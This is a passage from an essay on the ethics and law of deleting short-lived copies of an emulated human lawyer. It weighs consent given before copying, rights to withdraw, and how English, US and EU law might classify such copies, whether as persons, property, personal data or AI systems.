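If the operator ran 1,000 copies exactly in step and deleted 999 of them at ten o'clock, the survivor would remember the whole hour, including the decision to ring her brother, and would have the same next thought the others were about to have. People who call deletion killing because nobody continues from the copy's last state would have to say whether it is still killing when somebody continues from an identical state. Another commenter noted, and Wei Dai accepted, that this problem disappears once the copies diverge. In the standing example, each copy has done different work by ten, so no deleted copy leaves a survivor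 in an identical state.

### What a backup would have to hold

Aaronson's own essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, proposes a way to judge deletion without knowing whether emulations are conscious. He explores the idea that a biological brain may depend on quantum details that nobody can copy, and worries that an emulation's lack of those details would seem to excuse murdering it. He therefore opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He considers the destruction worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. Aaronson thinks this explains what is wrong with murder, hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria.

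By this standard, deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder unless there is a backup, in which case it is something like property damage. In a passage that Exolymph (2016) quotes, he says that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program "seems at most like assault" or a misdemeanour.

The nine o'clock saved state holds nothing from the copy's hour, so her deletion is a loss under Aaronson's principle. The loss is usually small, because what is deleted took only an hour to create and the operator has kept the contract. It would be larger if she had thought of something important and not written it down.

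An operator could make even that hour recoverable without archiving her. If the computers are deterministic, the operator need only keep the saved state and a record of everything that reached the copy during the hour, including any random numbers. Running the state again with the same inputs would reproduce every thought she had and end with the same lawyer at ten, determined to ring her brother, so deletion would destroy nothing irreversibly. The record might take up a few gigabytes, compared with a petabyte or more for a complete archive.

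But recovering the hour means running it again, and according to Duplication, this creates a second hour of experience. If the lawyer was terrified during the first hour, the lawyer in the replay will be terrified too. The replay also doesn't develop out of the deleted copy's last state, so someone who thinks survival requires that continuity will say that the deleted copy is still dead and the operator has made an exact duplicate of her.

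A copy that suffers is a harder test for Aaronson's principle. If an operator backs up a copy, tortures her for an hour, keeps a record of the inputs and deletes her, no knowledge or perspective is irrecoverably lost, so the principle gives the operator no reason to spare her the torture. This is because the principle makes no reference to anyone's experience, which Aaronson regards as a great advantage, since nobody may ever know whether emulations have any.

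## Whether an agreement made before copying binds the copy

Suppose the operator shows the lawyer the terms on the evening before the run. At nine the next morning, the operator will save her state and start 1,000 copies. Each copy will draft one contract, and at ten the operator will delete them all and pay the original a fee. The lawyer asks some questions and signs. A copy who wakes at nine remembers signing as clearly as the original does, and the operator will say she has no grounds for complaint.

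### The case for consent

Consenting on someone else's behalf usually involves guesswork. A son who agrees to surgery for his unconscious father has to imagine what his father would want. The copy knows what the lawyer wanted because, as far as she can remember, she wanted it herself. She shares the lawyer's reasons, taste for risk and opinion about whether deletion is death. The lawyer also knew the odds: at ten o'clock, 1,001 people would remember signing, and the operator would delete 1,000 of them.

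On this view, the lawyer took a gamble. A copy who objects at five past nine has learned only which of the 1,001 she is, and she knew the night before that nearly all of them would be copies. She can't cancel the bet now that she has lost, because nobody would agree to a bet that the loser could cancel. In the same way, a homeowner can't ask for the insurance premium back just because the house didn't burn down.

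It is possible to work out when the gamble would be worth taking. Let *G* be the value of the fee to the original, let each copy's pleasant hour be worth 1, and let *L* be what each copy loses by deletion. A lawyer who cares equally about all her successors should sign only if

*G* + 1,000 > 1,000 × *L*

If she thinks deletion is a little worse than forgetting an hour and sets *L* at 1.5, the fee has to be worth more than 500 pleasant hours to her. If she thinks each copy loses forty good years, or about 234,000 waking hours, the fee has to be worth more than 230 million pleasant hours, which is more than any fee is worth.

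A signature therefore suggests that the lawyer thinks deletion does a copy little harm, or that she doesn't care equally about all her successors. A lawyer who expects to be the original at ten o'clock and thinks of the copies as other people might sign for fifty dollars. She would be agreeing to the deaths of a thousand other people, which nobody has the authority to do. The operator can't tell from the signature which reason she had for signing.

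### Five past nine

The copy running in the morning gains nothing from the fee that the lawyer expected when she agreed the night before, because the money goes to the original. The copy may still think the bargain was fair, but if she doesn't, it is not obvious why what the lawyer wanted before copying should override what the copy wants now.

People do sometimes bind their later selves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Some patients with bipolar disorder sign instructions, while well, asking doctors to treat them during an episode even if they object. These arrangements seem reasonable because the later self won't be thinking clearly and the person will probably be grateful afterwards. Neither reason applies to the copy, who is thinking as clearly as the lawyer did and will be deleted before she could be grateful.

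Dutch euthanasia law makes a similar distinction. A doctor may act on a written request from a patient who has since lost the ability to express her will, and in 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands confirmed that this includes patients with advanced dementia. But a patient who can still decide for herself can change her mind, and so can the copy, though this only helps her if someone listens.

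The lawyer also can't learn from experience what she is agreeing to. A nurse who hates her first night shift remembers it when the hospital offers her another. If the lawyer signs every evening for a year, 365,000 copies may spend their last ten minutes in dread, and she will remember none of it. She will know only what the copies can tell her in messages the operator controls. Her consent would be much better informed if she could read unedited notes from randomly chosen copies before signing again.

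### A right to withdraw

Medical researchers face a milder form of this problem, since no volunteer knows what a trial will feel like before it starts. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, gives participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. Federal rules in the United States require researchers to tell volunteers that they can stop at any time without penalty. A volunteer's consent therefore lasts only as long as they choose to stay in the trial, even though they signed a form at the start.

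A volunteer who withdraws from a trial can go home, but if a copy stops drafting at half past nine and the operator deletes her immediately, she loses the half hour she had left. A useful right to withdraw would have to let her refuse deletion as well as work, and that could be expensive. If ten of 1,000 copies object, and the operator runs each of the ten for another forty years, it pays for about 3.5 million hours of computing to get 1,000 hours of drafting. Archiving the ten would be far cheaper, but it helps them only if somebody later resumes them.

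The copy would also have to be able to use the right without outside help. A copy running at a thousand times human speed finishes her hour in 3.6 seconds, before a judge or supervisor could read her complaint. The operator could give her a command that archives her immediately, explain it when she wakes, and promise not to punish her or the original for using it.

If 1,000 copies understood this command and none used it, the operator would have 1,000 current consents instead of a single one given before copying. Consent could take no stronger form. Offering the command also gives the operator a reason to look for someone whose copies never use it.

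### Choosing people who will agree

Shulman expects competition to reward operators who find willing people, whatever their reasons. Caplan makes a harsher prediction, that creators will pick docile workers from the start and breed emulations for docility, as farmers do with animals.

A mild version of this selection already happens in film and television. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, tells members that a producer can refuse to hire them if they won't consent to a digital replica, a computer-made version of their voice or likeness.

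Choosing a willing person doesn't by itself make her consent worthless. A hospital that fills its night shift with people who like working at night doesn't wrong them. The lawyer may have reached an unusual view of survival after years of thought, and she is just as entitled to act on it even though the operator searched a million people to find her.

But an operator can also search one person's saved states for one in which she would agree. An emulation that saves its state every five minutes during a sixteen-hour day has about 70,000 saved states after a year. Suppose the lawyer would refuse the terms in nearly all of them but accept on one evening in March, after a good dinner and a rousing speech. An operator who makes a thousand copies of her from that evening gets a thousand people who agree, though she would usually refuse. For much the same reason, hospitals avoid taking consent from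 patients who are drunk or sedated.

Shulman suggests that operators could make the copies more willing after copying, using the same rounds of teaching and selection that would improve their skills. After enough rounds, the operator would have designed that willingness, even if it originally came from a human being.

Selecting for this trait could endanger other people too. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its population in the retaliation. People who care about their own survival would be horrified. Emulations used to deletion and replacement might regard the losses as ordinary, since they could make new copies once they had rebuilt the hardware.

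### Sun Probe and the lawyer

Schwitzgebel and Garza oppose building minds that gladly sacrifice themselves. Their hardest case is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want to dive into the Sun. It spends three days collecting data, believes it is freely expressing its deepest values, and dies in ecstasy. Steve Petersen, a philosopher who defends creating willing artificial servants, would see little wrong with this if the probe still wanted to make the dive after careful reflection.

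Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the first probe with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, slowly forms its own values and chooses to become a solar scientist, then makes the same dive for the same reasons. By the end, the two probes may differ only in their memories, but Second Probe had years to consider other ways of living, so its choice is more fully its own. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that anyone who creates a being that can reflect on its values should give it a long opportunity to explore and change them.

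The lawyer is much more like Second Probe. Nobody built her to accept deletion, and she had forty years to form her opinions before the operator found her. Her copies come from the mind that lived through those years, so they share that history, even though the operator started them at nine. This part of the argument therefore doesn't apply to a human whom an operator merely chose.

It does apply to an operator who trains her afterwards, and perhaps to one who keeps using an old saved state. The original may decide at fifty that deletion is death after all and refuse to sign again, but copies made from the state saved when she was forty will still agree. Those copies had a chance to explore their values, but the operator stopped them at a convenient point and restarts them from there each time.

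Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue that a being with human moral status should appreciate its own value. They discuss a talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that is eager for diners to eat it. A cow that can converse with the diners as an equal should not think its life matters less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel's argument in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) no longer depends on how a being came by its values, only on what the mature person is willing to do.

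Schwitzgebel's example of self-respecting service is a man who has cleaned up a university cafeteria since the 1980s. He likes the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle in the desert at weekends. He obeys reasonable requests without treating his own interests as less important than anybody else's. A robot that chose such a life for similar reasons would quit if conditions became bad. Self-sacrifice can also be compatible with self-respect. A soldier's death to save a child may be admirable, but dying to spare a comrade a 5 percent risk of death would be a mistake.

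By that standard, a copy undervalues her life if she believes deletion is death and accepts it so that a client can have a contract by ten o'clock. An emulated treaty inspector with the same belief who accepts deletion to prevent a war may not be undervaluing hers. A copy who agrees with Parfit thinks she is giving up only an hour of life, and that what matters to her will continue in the original. Even if she is wrong about survival, she need not lack self-respect.

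Schwitzgebel's thought experiment could help to tell these two copies apart. Someone sees a train full of passengers in a mirror and thinks that they all deserve respect. It would be strange if he then recognised one of them as himself and decided that this one did not. An operator could ask the lawyer what she would think if a stranger signed the same terms. If she says that the stranger's copies would lose only an hour, her agreement expresses a belief about deletion. If she says that they would die for a trivial reason, but that her own copies don't matter, something is wrong with her agreement.

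Schwitzgebel blames a person's lack of self-respect on whoever created the conditions that led to it. An operator that finds a lawyer with too little self-respect didn't cause her attitude, but if it copied her a million times, it would create a million people who share it. Schwitzgebel's larger objection is to a society divided between masters and people who never refuse them. Choosing whom to copy could produce that society as surely as designing the workers could, even if each worker had come to her attitude freely. Schwitzgebel accepts that this won't persuade a classical utilitarian, since the willing workers might be very happy.

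### Who is a party to the contract

Even sincere and well-considered consent has legal effect only if the law connects it to the copy. The US Supreme Court said in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a contract cannot bind someone who isn't a party to it. No court has had to decide whether a copy is the person who signed, another person or no person at all. Whether the agreement binds the copy depends partly on which of these the law takes the copy to be.

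If the copy is the signatory, she owes the operator an hour's work, but she also has as good a claim as the original to the lawyer's fee, house and job. The operator would like to treat her as the lawyer when it deletes her, but not when she asks for the money. The contract could address this by having the lawyer give up, before copying, any claim her copies might have to her property. But a copy could still break the contract, as any signatory can, and she would have nothing to pay damages with.

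If the copy is somebody else, English law would let her benefit from the contract more easily than it would bind her to it. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, a person can enforce a term meant for her benefit even if she didn't exist when the parties made the contract. The contract only has to identify her by name, class or description, and "every copy started from the nine o'clock state" would probably be enough. If the operator had promised each copy a telephone call to her husband, she might be able to sue for the call, but the Act doesn't let the parties impose duties on her.

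English law on new companies supports the same conclusion. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), promoters had bought wine for a hotel company that did not yet exist. The court held the promoters liable and said the company could not take over the contract by approving it later. American courts generally do let a company adopt such a contract after it is formed, sometimes just by acting on it. An operator in the United States might therefore argue that a copy adopts the lawyer's agreement when she starts drafting, but that argument would be weak if she had no realistic way to decline.

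If the law does not recognize the copy as a person, the contract is an agreement between the original and the operator about the use of data. The copy's protest at five past nine then has no legal effect, however reasonable it is.

### What a contract cannot authorise

If deletion counted in law as killing a person, the signed agreement would not clear the operator of a crime. In England, consent is no defence to murder. In Germany, killing someone at their express and earnest request is still a crime, though it carries a lighter sentence of six months to five years in prison. The Netherlands lets doctors end a patient's life only under strict conditions, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and a copy of a healthy lawyer made to draft a contract would not meet them.

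Calling the agreement a fair gamble would not help much either. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a federal judge in Philadelphia told the jury that sailors in an overloaded lifeboat should have drawn lots before throwing passengers overboard. English judges rejected that reasoning in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), after two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The sailors in both cases feared for their lives, whereas the operator only wants to free up its processors.

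Slavery law also limits what people can agree to. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude separately, though one of Caplan's readers, replying to another's suggestion of copying people who enjoy servitude, said that slavery under the US Constitution is involuntary by definition. A person who entered service willingly can still end up in involuntary servitude if they can't leave, and the copy can't leave. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court held that forcing someone to work off a debt is involuntary servitude even if the debtor originally agreed to it.

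The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017), about migrants from Bangladesh who picked strawberries under armed guard and did not receive their wages. They had taken the jobs willingly, but the court held that work can be forced labour even if the worker agreed to it beforehand.

Courts also refuse to order people to carry out personal work. In the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), a judge stopped the singer Johanna Wagner from performing for a rival theatre but would not make her sing for the one that had hired her. California's Civil Code likewise bars such orders. If these rules applied to the copy, she could stop drafting at ten past nine and owe at most damages. The rules protect human workers because an employer needs a court's help to force someone to work. The operator can force the copy to work without a court by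 threatening to delete her a minute later if she stops.

Courts in California can also refuse to enforce a contract that was unconscionable when the parties made it. They look for an unfair bargaining process and for terms that greatly favour one side. A copying clause hidden in the paperwork for a brain scan would be vulnerable to challenge on this ground. An operator who paid for the lawyer to get independent legal advice, gave her a month to think and offered her a large fee could probably defeat such a challenge, at least if the court counted only the two of them as parties, because the terms are excellent for her. They would look one-sided only if the court considered what the copies get.

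### Digital replicas

The closest existing rules concern actors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, *AB 2602* (2024), reports that the bill's author worried performers were unknowingly signing away rights to their "digital selves" in clauses buried in contracts. The bill became law in September 2024 (CalMatters, *AB 2602*, 2024).

Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a contract clause is unenforceable if three conditions are all met. The clause lets a replica do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had no suitable representation. Suitable representation means either a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a signed document, or a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas. Either a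 reasonably specific description or suitable representation can therefore save a clause. A vague clause also survives if the uses fit the original contract and the character of the recorded performance.

New York's law, *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (New York State Senate, 2025), sets almost the same conditions and makes the offending clause void as contrary to public policy. It applies only to contracts signed or changed on or after January 1, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California's law depends instead on the date of the replica's performance, so it can also cover older contracts. Both laws were still in force in late 2026.

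The actors' union has won stronger terms. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that under the union's 2023 contract, a producer owns the replica it makes of an actor for a film, but must describe the intended use and get her consent. The producer must ask again before using the replica in another project or in a different way. It must also give her 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or ask when it hires her if that is less than 48 hours before the scan.

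In 2026 the union's members approved a new agreement by 91.4 percent, according to Screen Daily. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists its terms, which run from July 2026 to June 2030. The protections now cover replicas that producers make from existing footage without a scan. Producers must limit access to replicas, and a producer who sells one usually remains responsible for how the buyer uses it. From July 2027, producers of new productions will also need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language.

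The new agreement also makes consent partly revocable. Under the 2023 terms, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand. Under the 2026 terms, a producer may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to do the work herself.

An operator that followed the union's rules would have to ask the original before making each new batch of copies and tell her what the copies would do. It could not keep relying on a state she saved ten years ago, and it would remain responsible if it sold that state to somebody else. These rules would prevent some of the worst abuses of an old agreement, but they would still leave every decision to the original.

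SAG-AFTRA's rules on digital replicas exist to protect actors' work and their control over their own image. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, compared replicas with "synthetics", artificial performers that don't depict any particular actor. He said the two can do much the same things, but behind a replica there is a union member who is owed pay and has a right to consent. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, takes the same approach. It would give everyone a property right in their own voice and visual likeness, which they could license but not transfer during their lifetime, according to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026, and it then went to the full Senate, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image,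 Likeness And Voice* (2026).

This approach makes sense for today's replicas, which are sounds and moving pictures that nobody thinks can suffer, but it fits an emulation badly. California and New York both define a replica by its resemblance to someone's voice or likeness, so a copy who only drafts contracts probably isn't one. California's definition might cover a video call between the copy and a client, but only if the "actual individual" did not perform in it or somebody materially altered the fundamental character of the performance. If the copy is the same person as the lawyer, the actual individual did perform, and the law doesn't apply unless somebody altered the call in that way. If she isn't, the law protects the lawyer from misuse of her image but doesn't protect the copy. Under the 2026 union terms, an original who went on strike could stop her replicas from working, but a copy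 who wanted to strike would have no such right.

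## What existing law would take the copy to be

A copy could have a right to strike, or any other legal right, only if the law counted her as a person. Legal systems recognise two kinds of person. Human beings are natural persons simply by being human. A juridical person is anything else that the law allows to hold rights and duties, such as a company, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that states have also given personhood to temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador.

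Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, distinguishes two kinds of reason for making something a legal person. Instrumental reasons concern convenience, as with companies, since it is easier to sue one company than ten thousand shareholders. Inherent reasons concern moral worth, and they were the reasons for recognising slaves and married women as full persons. Either kind might support making a copy a legal person.

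If the law does not treat the copy as a person, it could treat her as property, as personal data about the original or as an artificial intelligence system. No court or legislature has decided which, so any conclusion is an untested inference from rules that lawmakers wrote for newborns, bitcoins and customer records.

### A natural person

If the copy is a natural person, deleting her could be murder. Judges, not Parliament, defined that crime in England and Wales. According to *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, a person commits murder if they are sane and unlawfully kill a "reasonable creature" who is "in being", outside wartime, with intent to kill or cause grievous bodily harm.

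Most elements of murder would be easy to prove. Whoever deletes the copy does it on purpose, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove a motive, so it doesn't matter that the operator only wanted its processors back. The difficulty is that the victim must be a reasonable creature in being. According to the guidance, a reasonable creature is a human being, and "in being" means "born alive and breathing through its own lungs". The copy was never born and has no lungs. Manslaughter requires the same kind of victim, so a lesser charge would not help.

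A prosecutor could answer that the rule about lungs is meant to mark when a baby becomes separate from its mother. A patient who has spent years on a ventilator can still be murdered. If the copy is the lawyer, it satisfied the rule some forty years ago, when the lawyer was born and took a breath.

If the copy and the original are the same person, as this answer implies, the defence can argue that nobody has died, because the original is still alive. To convict, the prosecutor has to argue that the copy was the lawyer when the lawyer was born but was somebody else when the copy died. That is consistent on David Lewis's account of splitting, in which two people shared the lawyer's life until nine o'clock, but few jurors will know it.

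The section of the U.S. Code that defines "person" to include infants born alive neither makes the copy a person nor prevents a court from calling her one. Under *"Person", "human being", "child", and "individual" as including born-alive infant* (2024), those four words "shall include" every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. To qualify, the infant must have left its mother completely and then have shown a heartbeat, breathing, a pulsing umbilical cord or definite movement of its voluntary muscles. The copy has shown none of these, but "include" does not mean "include only". The Code's first section uses the same verb to bring companies within the word "person", although they meet none of the conditions for infants. Congress added the section on infants through the *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002*, whose stated purpose was to protect infants.

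But criminal courts are reluctant to read such words broadly. In *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), a man had attacked his pregnant former wife and killed the fetus. California's murder statute then covered only the killing of a "human being". The state's supreme court held that the legislators who wrote it had meant somebody born alive, and that widening the meaning afterward would deny the defendant fair warning. The legislature added "or a fetus" to the statute the same year. Even a court convinced that copies are people might, for the same reason, acquit the first operator prosecuted for deleting one and leave the legislature to change the law for later cases.

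The operator's state of mind could matter too. An employee who honestly believes that the copy is not conscious may not intend to kill anyone. But an employee who knows that the copy thinks and feels, and assumes that the law does not treat her as a person, has made a mistake about the law, which is usually no excuse.

Kamil Muzyka, one of the few legal writers to discuss emulated humans specifically, thinks a court could find an emulation to be human by analogy with prosthetics. In the 2013 essay *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka reasons that someone with an artificial arm is still a human being, as is someone with an artificial part in their brain after an injury, so a wholly artificial brain should still contain a human being. This is a good argument for a person who moves into a machine, but it is weaker for a copy, because she replaces nobody and the person she came from is still there.

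Muzyka suggests three arrangements for that situation. The upload could stay paused until the original dies. It could count as an adolescent for three to five years, with the original countersigning most of what it does, and then become a separate adult. Or it could be an independent adult from the start, like a grown child, with the same surname but no share in the original's copyrights or seats on company boards.

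The first arrangement would rule out short-lived copies. Under the second, a one-hour copy would be a minor for her whole existence, and her guardian would be the person paid to let the operator delete her. Courts do not normally let a guardian profit from a ward's death. The third fits the copy best because it gives her a legal existence of her own without giving her the lawyer's house. It is also the worst for the operator, because killing somebody's grown child is plainly homicide.

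### A juridical person

A legislature could make each copy a juridical person without deciding whether she is human or feels anything. The law might then treat deleting her like dissolving a company.

Dissolving a company is slow. When the directors of an English company ask for its removal from the register, the registrar has to publish a notice and wait at least two months so that creditors and others can object. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through more than 160 years in that time. A court can also usually restore a dissolved company within six years, and the law then treats it as though it had never been dissolved. Dissolving a company is therefore much more like archiving a copy than deleting her.

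The comparison between deleting a copy and dissolving a company fails in a more basic way, because dissolution ends a legal status without stopping anyone's thoughts. If a legislature gave each copy her own company, deleting a copy would not dissolve her company, nor would dissolving the company stop the copy from running. If the company owned her code, the code would pass to the Crown, as the property of dissolved English companies generally does.

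The instrumental case for making copies juridical persons is weak. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Chesterman objects that a robot which owns nothing can't pay damages, and that its maker could use it to avoid liability. Both problems would be worse with short-lived copies. If a copy drafts a faulty clause and is deleted within the hour, a client who discovers the fault months later will want to sue an operator that can pay damages, not one of a thousand companies that have no assets and whose only worker has been deleted.

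The inherent case for personhood is stronger for an emulated human than for the machines Chesterman discusses. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could grant AI personhood, but that none has to and none should for now. That would change if a machine demonstrably experienced the world, felt obligation and could explain its actions. The copy would explain her drafting as well as any lawyer, and would insist that she owed it to the client to finish. Caplan and Chalmers disagree about whether she experiences anything, and it is hard to imagine a demonstration that would satisfy both.

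The failed lawsuits on behalf of chimpanzees also give the copy some support. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee called Tommy as a person with a right to liberty. It reasoned that rights come with duties, which a chimpanzee can't bear, and did not dispute his intelligence. Critics replied that infants and people in comas can't bear duties either, and another New York court answered that they are still members of the human community. The copy can bear duties, because she can keep a promise, break a contract and understand a court order. She would therefore qualify as a person under the first court's reasoning, but the second court's answer would bring back the dispute over whether she is human.

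### Property

João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin describe how the law might treat uploaded people if nobody made new rules for them. Their 2021 JURIST commentary, *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, analyses the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company called Horizen runs the minds of people who have died. The uploads can't own property, make contracts or earn money. The living relatives who pay for their accounts can freeze, alter or delete them. The activists in the series campaign for everybody to have the right to be uploaded, but don't object to any of these conditions.

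The series is fiction, and Marinotti and Lubin use it as a thought experiment. They argue that lawmakers could bring this about just by continuing to ignore uploads, without ever declaring them property. Under such a regime, deleting the copies at ten o'clock would be no different from an owner throwing out their belongings.

Whether an operator could strictly own a copy is less clear, at least in England. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things one can physically possess, such as a bicycle, and rights one can enforce in court, such as a debt. Digital assets don't fit either kind. Since December 2, 2025, under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing can be property in England, Wales and Northern Ireland even if it belongs to neither. The Act doesn't list what qualifies, so judges will have to decide.

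They are likely to look at the work of the Law Commission, which proposed the Act. *Digital assets as personal property* reports the Commission's conclusion that "certain" digital assets, including crypto-tokens, can be property. Ordinary files did not pass the Commission's tests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a thing has to be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it prevents others from making equivalent use of it at the same time, and it has to exist independently of any legal rights in it. A bitcoin is rivalrous because the system stops its owner from spending it twice. Another firm, Wiggin, lists digital files among the things that fail.

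The saved state is a digital file, and it fails the Law Commission's test for property because it can be duplicated, which is also what makes it useful. A rival operator with a duplicate could start a thousand lawyers from it without taking anything away from the first operator. A running copy is a little more like a bitcoin, since two clients can't both have her full attention at the same time, but an operator could duplicate her at any moment too. A court applying the Commission's tests would probably find that the operator owns its computers and controls the data on them through contracts, confidentiality and perhaps copyright, but doesn't own the copy herself.

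Suppose an intruder breaks into the system at half past nine and deletes all 1,000 copies. In England this would probably not be criminal damage, because that offence covers only tangible property, and altering a computer's contents counts as damage only if it physically impairs the machine. Prosecutors would instead use the Computer Misuse Act 1990, under which someone who deliberately impairs a computer or its data without authority can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The operator would be the victim. If the operator instead deleted the copies itself at ten, it would commit no offence, because it has authority over its own computers.

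The operator also wants to keep what the copies wrote, but having called them things might weaken its claim to that work. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human authors, a rule that a federal appeals court upheld in 2025. If the copies are not human, an American operator may have no copyright in its 1,000 contracts. It would therefore benefit if the law treated the copies as human while they were drafting but not when they were deleted at ten o'clock. Chinese law could be more favorable to the operator. Marinotti and Lubin cite a Shenzhen court that in 2020 protected an article written by a program called Dreamwriter and gave the rights to Tencent, the program's owner.

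Muzyka thought that treating uploads purely as property would lead to a great deal of abuse, and described a legal status between property and personhood. An upload could have certain protections, as livestock do. The law would forbid harmful alterations and let the owner dispose of the upload only for approved reasons and by approved methods.

A legal status like an animal's might do little to protect the copy from deletion. England's Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause an animal unnecessary suffering, but exempts destroying an animal in an appropriate and humane manner. The Act applies only to vertebrates, so it doesn't cover an emulation. A similar law for emulations would forbid an operator to spend the hour frightening the copy but allow the operator to delete her painlessly at the end. People who think a brief life is acceptable if it is good may agree with that result.

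### Personal data about the original

In the European Union, the operator would also have to deal with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, and mentions factors specific to a person's physical, genetic or mental identity (quoted in Korff 2025, *The Data Protection Officer's GDPR Handbook*). A file containing nearly everything the lawyer knows, fears and remembers is a very clear example of personal data, provided the lawyer is still alive.

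The definition looks stable. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on a position for simplifying the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version would keep the present definition, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times. Talks with the European Parliament can't start until the Parliament has its own position.

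If the copies are data about the original, she can have them erased. Article 17, the *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, lets a person demand that whoever controls data about her erase it without undue delay. *Right of deletion*, a page from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, lists the grounds for such a demand. They include that the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, or that she has withdrawn her consent and no other legal basis remains.

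So the original might change her mind while the copies are running and demand that the operator erase the saved state and everything started from it. Even if a thousand copies begged to go on running, their views would carry no weight, because the right to erasure belongs to the person the data are about. In practice, an operator normally has up to a month to respond, and the copies would be gone long before then.

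The right to erasure would matter far more for the saved state. An original who later came to regard deletion as death could demand that her old saved state be erased, so that the operator could not start more copies from it.

Data protection law might require deletion even when nobody asks for it. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs them. At ten o'clock the operator has its contracts and no further use for the copies. If it archived them out of kindness, a regulator could ask why it was storing a thousand complete records of the lawyer's mind. A rule meant to protect the lawyer would then favour erasing the copies over archiving them, which is the only precaution that would allow them to be run again.

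Other people may also have rights over the file, because what the lawyer remembers about her husband, her brother and her clients is arguably their personal data. If she divorces, her former husband might ask the operator to erase what it holds about him. Nobody knows how to remove one person from an emulated memory, so the operator might have to refuse or delete the whole emulation. The right to erasure has exceptions, but lawmakers did not write them with a person's memories of a spouse in mind.

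All this assumes that the lawyer is alive. The GDPR does not apply to the data of the dead (Recital 27, reproduced in ISW Legal's *Not Applicable to Data of Deceased Persons*). The biological lawyer would probably have died when she was scanned, leaving an emulation as the original. The GDPR protects natural persons (Article 1, in *GDPR recitals and articles*, 2017). If an emulation isn't one, the saved state isn't the data of anyone the GDPR protects, so nobody has a GDPR right to have it erased.

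Member states can fill this gap with their own rules, and some have. Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after a death. Spain lets relatives and heirs ask for a dead person's data to be erased unless that person had forbidden it. A Spanish widower could therefore try to have an emulation of his wife erased even if it remembers marrying him and wants to keep running. Muzyka suggested that the law might treat uploads like human remains, protected from desecration, and imagined the opposite problem. A family that can't let go might switch on a dead relative for birthdays and anniversaries, which Muzyka thought could drive anyone insane.

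If the copy is herself a natural person, the position changes because the data are then about her. The right to erasure would be of little use to a copy who wants to be kept, but Article 18 could help. It lets a person require an organisation to keep storing data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. A copy who intended to sue the operator for trying to kill her might then force it to archive her, provided she made the request before ten.

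### An artificial intelligence system

A computer that read a file and drafted a contract would look like an AI to someone who had never heard of whole brain emulation, and the European Union's AI Act might well classify it as one. The Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. It could apply even though nobody designed the lawyer's mind, because somebody designed the system that runs it. The Act imposes duties on the companies that supply and use such systems, for the benefit of the people the systems affect. It gives the systems themselves no rights, so an operator has no duty under the Act to a copy it deletes.

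Some American states have ruled out such rights in advance. Idaho's law, in force since July 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. In 2023, North Dakota excluded much the same things from the definition of "person" in its legal code. Since May 2024, Utah has barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and the weather. These lists suggest that the legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature as about AI.

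Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, covers only AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from becoming legal persons, marrying, owning property or running companies. The bill lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026.

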